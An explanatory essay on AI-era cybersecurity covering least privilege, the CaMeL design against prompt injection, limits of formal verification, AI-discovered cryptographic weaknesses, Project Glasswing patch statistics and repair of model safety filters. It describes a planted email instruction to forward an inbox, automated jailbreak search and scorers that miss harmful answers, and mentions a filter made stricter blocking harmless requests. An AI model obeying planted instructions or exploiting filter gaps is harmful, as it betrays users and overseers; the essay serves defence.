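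The code that checks a login can contain mistakes, and some of the login flaws that Mythos Preview found let strangers make themselves administrators. The model also found errors in popular cryptography libraries, including one that let an attacker bypass checks on the certificates computers use to confirm each other's identity.

A company therefore needs to limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions its job requires. A chatbot that answers questions about deliveries needs to read the current customer's orders, but it doesn't need to change prices or read other customers' orders. Network separation applies the same idea to machines, so the chatbot's server can't connect to the payroll database. TrustedSec notes that a machine with no route to another part of the network doesn't gain one "because someone wrote a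 better prompt".

*AI Security Asymmetry* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes such boundaries as deleting an attacker's paths. It puts encryption and multi-factor login in a weaker group of measures that only make a path harder to travel. This seems to underrate encryption, since automated agents still have no practical chance of guessing a random 128-bit key. But the grouping makes sense if the concern is theft, because a thief with stolen credentials can get through a login but can't use a connection that doesn't exist.

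Removing data and tools is often the simplest measure. An intruder can't steal conversations that the company has deleted, or misuse a payment tool that nobody connected to the model. Removal also leaves less to search. If each internal service has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a usable gap, an intruder who can reach 10,000 services will almost certainly find one, while an intruder who can reach only 20 has about a 2 per cent chance. But batch-level monitoring needs some of the records that a cautious company would like to delete.

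TrustedSec's main complaint is that almost nobody applies these controls consistently. Companies make exceptions for old software, leave installations half finished, and enforce a rule in one department while only recording violations in another. An agent that can keep trying is well suited to finding the gaps between controls.

A search can also find a flaw that an attacker can use before reaching any of these barriers. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber gave four agents a clean copy of WordPress, the website software, and asked for a way to take over a typical installation without logging in. He specified a typical installation because models will otherwise report attacks that work only with unlikely settings. The agents found a way to do it through the core program, which people had been examining for more than 20 years. WordPress released fixes and forced automatic updates.

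TrustedSec points out that the flaw was so dangerous because anyone on the internet could reach it. The same flaw on an internal network would have been much less useful to an attacker, who would first need a stolen account or another way in.

### Containing a model that someone has deceived

Authentication can't help much when a legitimate user's own agent opens an email containing planted instructions. The model is allowed to read the email and may also be allowed to do what it asks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions and broke most of them, so a designer should assume that someone will eventually deceive the model and limit what it can do afterwards.

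Operating systems have long had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents, treating the model as an untrusted user and the software that runs it as a kernel that must approve the model's actions.

They then examined four widely used open-source agents, including one built with security as a main goal and another that runs an existing agent inside a protected environment. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents put trusted instructions and untrusted material into the same model input. They also processed incoming text and enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level, so an attacker who took over the part that reads messages might get past those limits too.

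Agents of this kind often come with written security instructions. Pirch and colleagues note that only the model enforces these instructions, so later text can override them. They found that well-known operating-system techniques could fix many of the agents' weaknesses, but that some of what agents do remains insecure by design.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates trusted from untrusted text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes one model that plans the task without ever receiving output from tools or outside agents, and a second, quarantined model that processes the untrusted text but makes no decisions.

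Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the invoice number in a supplier's latest email and send it to the accounts department. The planner decides in advance to open the email, extract a number and send it to accounts. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, it may completely mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot send anything, and the planner, which can act, never receives the instruction.

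The email can still supply a false invoice number. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes injections that give an agent a different task from those that corrupt the information it uses for the right one. Splitting the work between two models deals with the first problem but leaves much of the second.

For that reason, CaMeL also has rules about data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a layer that checks each use of a tool based partly on where the data came from. A sandbox that allows email can't stop a plausible message that contains stolen data, but a CaMeL rule could block sending the contents of a private file to an address that came from an untrusted message. Still, no rule about where data came from can establish that an invoice number is correct.

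This containment doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so an attacker who tries a million wordings still can't get more than the rules allow. They would do better to look for a gap in the rules or in the program that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises writing the plans in a restricted form of Python, because features of the language make it hard to guarantee where data can flow.

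The design also suits some jobs better than others. An assistant told to "deal with my inbox" can't plan everything before reading the messages, because they determine what needs doing. Letting it replan after reading them would bring back some of the danger.

### What a proof covers

Access rules only work if the code that enforces them is sound. Formal verification can prove that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Testing can't do this, because even a 20-byte input has about 10^48 possible values, far more than any fuzzer could try.

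Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel. But in October, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

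EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs for the 123 libraries apply only to 239 entry points, the places where fuzzers feed data into a library. They show that for inputs under 64 megabytes, the test program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't cover other functions a library may contain that these test programs never call. They also don't rule out security flaws that cause none of these failures, such as letting someone in without a password.

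The proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, but x86 processors are much more widely used. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof covering a complete program of a common type on 64-bit x86 Linux. The proof is about the machine code itself, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

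An experiment with another verified program suggests where flaws remain. Ten agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher removed the proofs and documentation and had a Claude agent attack the remaining code. After about 19 hours and 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

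It did find two bugs outside the proofs. One let a malicious file crash lean-zip's unverified archive reader. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, and it affected every version of Lean. The proofs had greatly reduced what an attacker could usefully search, but lean-zip still depended on code that the proofs didn't cover.

A proof can also establish the wrong property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding exactly what the program should do and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, but other evidence supports their argument.

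Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), a critic's account of a verified cryptography library, reports that part of the library's formal specification described a different function from the official standard. The mistake had been there since the specification's first version in August 2024. The checking tools had also accepted, without proof, that the program matched the specification, although the project's status file listed that part as verified. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes on behalf of Cryspen, the library's maker, that the company always explains to customers what it verifies and what it assumes. Cryspen was nevertheless revising its documentation to make this clearer.

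### When the mathematics fails

Nearly every barrier that relies on a key depends on the unproved assumption that attackers have no method much faster than trying the possible keys. In the earlier example, a search for a random 128-bit key would cost about 10^26 dollars. A mathematical discovery that cut the work by a factor of 2^60 would reduce this to about 150 million dollars, which a government could afford. Without such a discovery, computing would have to become about a billion billion times cheaper to reduce the cost by the same amount.

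AI has begun to find shortcuts, though no published one weakens a cipher in use nearly so drastically. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

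Such discoveries can be hard to check. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing that it recovers keys. A subtler improvement, such as the one against AES, is harder to confirm. A formal proof can help, but experts may still have to check that the theorem describes the right problem.

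On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to keep the internet secure. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, the flaws were there all along and better programming won't remove them. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

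CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected cryptography or said whether the findings break any standard completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the barrier is left.

Earlier that week, Anthropic had published an unrelated result about two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Anthropic said its method posed no practical threat but left it "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. Officials are urging organisations to move to the new standards from older cryptography that has an undisclosed weakness. That advice is still reasonable, because the new standards' published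 weakness is theoretical and they rely on different mathematics from the older methods.

Anthropic and OpenAI are relying on secrecy to gain time. They have restricted access to the December findings and are not publishing their methods. They also acknowledge that American companies aren't the only ones doing this research, so somebody else may find the same weaknesses. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and to finish the critical systems earlier. The US government's deadline for its agencies is 2030.

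An organisation can switch much faster if it knows where it uses each algorithm. In its advisory, the NSA tells operators of national security systems to list those uses and to deal with equipment they can't update. Otto reports that the advisory treats the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than the algorithm's strength. But replacement protects only future messages. If an attacker has already copied encrypted records and the old cipher later fails, the owner can't re-encrypt the attacker's copy.

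## Can defenders find and fix the flaws first?

A program with an undiscovered flaw is safe only until somebody finds the flaw, much like a service at an unlisted address, and agents have made flaws easier to find. But the program's owner can search too, and once the owner has repaired a flaw, no later search will find it. Whether easier search favours attackers therefore depends largely on who searches first and how long the repair takes.

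### What defenders have on their side

A software company can search its code for flaws before release, when outsiders don't yet have a copy. It also has the source code, which makes flaws easier to find, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron imagine companies automatically finding and fixing flaws as a routine part of building software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many of the organisations with access to Mythos Preview already use it to write patches and check code before release.

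Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who later gets an equally good model will have 271 fewer flaws to find.

Fuzzing is an encouraging precedent. Carlini and colleagues recall that when large-scale fuzzing began, some worried it would help attackers find flaws faster. It did, but fuzzing is now a standard defensive tool, and the OSS-Fuzz project uses it to test important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too, after a transition that may be rough.

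Fuzzing is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the crashes it finds are hard to dispute, whereas people can argue about many of the logic errors that agents report. Years of fuzzing also left many flaws for agents to find, including the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg. Defenders may find most of the flaws that one tool can detect, but when a better tool appears, they will again have to find new flaws before attackers do.

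### What attackers have on theirs

A defender has to fix every flaw that matters, because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and each 20-dollar run has a 4 per cent chance of finding one. An attacker can expect to pay 500 dollars for a flaw. If the defender fixes 90 of them, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent and the expected cost rises to 5,000 dollars. This tenfold increase adds only a little over three bits of protection.

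Some real flaws are easier to find than others. Schneier expects AI to remove the obvious ones first, so the cost of finding each remaining flaw should rise faster than in this example. It may still be low compared with what a government or a criminal group would pay for a flaw in widely used software.

A published patch can also help attackers, because it reveals a flaw that remains in every system that hasn't been updated. Mythos Preview took less than a day to turn one published Linux flaw into a working exploit. A company that takes a month to install updates may therefore be exposed for most of that month. Schneier, Adkins and Evron warned in October 2025 that defenders could no longer assume they would have time to patch.

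### Project Glasswing after seven months

Project Glasswing, the largest attempt to give defenders a head start, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan (Quartz, 2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. In October Anthropic said they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The company had surveyed only some of the partners and thought the true impact was at least five times greater.

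Outsiders can't check these totals. KIberblick points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can measure only Anthropic's separate work on open-source software.

In April, maintainers (the people who look after open-source projects) had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported and the number that maintainers had patched by 22 May. Anthropic (2026) has since updated these figures to 2 November.

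| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, even though the share with a patch doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Some of the remaining reports are recent, and others may be duplicates or mistakes, so 4,500 overstates the work left.

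VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes because it relies on those marked in Anthropic's public ledger. The true number is probably higher, since VulnCheck's own list of published flaws credited to Anthropic has 442 entries. VulnCheck says attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. That is somewhat reassuring, but the list leaves out flaws that are still secret, and an attacker who found one would try to keep it quiet.

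Many of the flaws are less serious than Mythos Preview's ratings suggest. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that it rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91 per cent were real, but rated only 62 per cent of the total high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Maintainers still can't safely ignore the less serious flaws, because attackers often combine several of them.

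Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched by the time of the May figures, and criticised Anthropic for asking outsiders to trust it. The lack of patches is partly explained by the programme being only six weeks old. But in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### Where repairs get stuck

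Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real before it can be fixed, and most of Anthropic's candidate flaws have not yet been confirmed. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that a shortage of human reviewers was holding it back. Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports straight from the model to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as suited to projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. This condition matters because the service saves Anthropic's reviewers time by giving maintainers more to check.

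Maintainers also need time to write and test a patch. Several told Anthropic in May that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. The company said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can't include flaws that were still unpatched, so the typical wait is probably longer.

By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, about 3,000 more than they were known to have patched. Some of those acknowledgements may have been rejections. Even so, getting maintainers to read the reports no longer seems to be the main problem.

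Companies can fix their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a business's code and suggests fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source projects. Anthropic plausibly attributes the difference to staffing, since a company can tell its own staff to fix its code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The customers may also have chosen easier flaws.

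AI can also write patches, but Schneier is less confident about this than about its ability to find flaws, because a patch often requires a broader understanding of the program and more testing. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. A maintainer who accepts such patches without review could fix a known flaw and unknowingly add another.

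TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic is also putting 35 million dollars of credits into open-source security, partly to automate patching. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites in June to give critical projects a shared response team. The team may be more useful than the credits if maintainers are mainly short of people to review patches.

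Finally, users have to install the patch, and Anthropic's count of 629 doesn't show how many have done so. Large organisations test updates first because a bad one can stop their systems working. Some older devices can't take updates at all, and nobody supplies updates for others.

Schneier suggests that AI could shorten the testing by writing more reliable patches and trying them out on a simulated copy of the customer's system. If it can't, attackers will still have time to exploit a flaw after its patch comes out.

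### How long to keep a flaw secret

By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the wait for flaws Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic will aim to share details after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Anthropic will generally hold back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch to give users time to install it.

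Automated agents make flaws easier to find, which is a good reason to shorten the disclosure period. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each day of finding a reported flaw, the chance of finding it is about 60 per cent within 90 days and about 26 per cent within 30. The real daily chance is unknown, but different researchers do find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, although some may be flaws that its own agents found twice.

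A shorter deadline does harm if the maintainer can't meet it, because attackers can then read about a flaw that nobody has fixed. This could happen often, since about one in eight reported flaws is known to have a patch. Anthropic will give a maintainer who is making progress 14 more days, and says it will try to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. Thirty days seems reasonable for a company with a full-time security team, but when a project is run by a few volunteers, Anthropic may have to choose between sending fewer reports and publishing flaws before they are fixed.

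### Repairing a model's safeguards

AI developers can repair a filter without some of these delays, because they don't have to wait for volunteers or for users to install anything. They can also attack it automatically without losing accounts. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent and one phrasing in 10,000 works, a million attempts would cost $1,000 and find about 100 successes.

Acting on those successes is harder. If a program fails to check the length of its input, adding the check stops every attack that relied on the missing check. Training a filter on 100 phrasings will teach it to block most of them and some similar ones, but nobody can predict how many others it will miss. The developer could make the filter stricter, but it would then block more harmless requests, as happened when Anthropic repaired Fable 5's cyber filter.

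The developer also has no clear signal, such as a software crash, that an attack succeeded. A person or another model has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and people disagree about what counts. If a developer chose training examples with an automatic scorer like FAR.AI's, which missed a third of the harmful biological answers, the missed answers would never enter the training data. The next round of testing would miss them too, so the measured failure rate could fall to zero while the model still gave harmful answers.

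Anthropic's classifiers are the best evidence that repeated testing can bring lasting gains. Red-teamers needed nearly four times as many attempts per high-risk flaw against the final version as against the separate filters, though this comparison rests on a small number of flaws. The improvement came with changes to the design, which suggests that developers gain more from working out why a group of attacks succeeds than from blocking each attack.

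However, that evidence comes largely from human red-teamers, so it is of little use for judging automated testing alone. Other results are less encouraging. Adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and in FAR.AI's random search Grok 4.5 was easier to jailbreak than Grok 4.3. None of these studies compared a model that had been through repeated rounds of automated attack and repair with a copy that had not.

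A developer could run a simpler test by leaving one method of attack out of the repairs and measuring, after each round, how much effort it takes to break the model that way. If the effort keeps rising, the repairs are protecting against more than the attacks that prompted them. If it stays flat while the other attacks become harder, the filter has probably learned to recognise only those other attacks.
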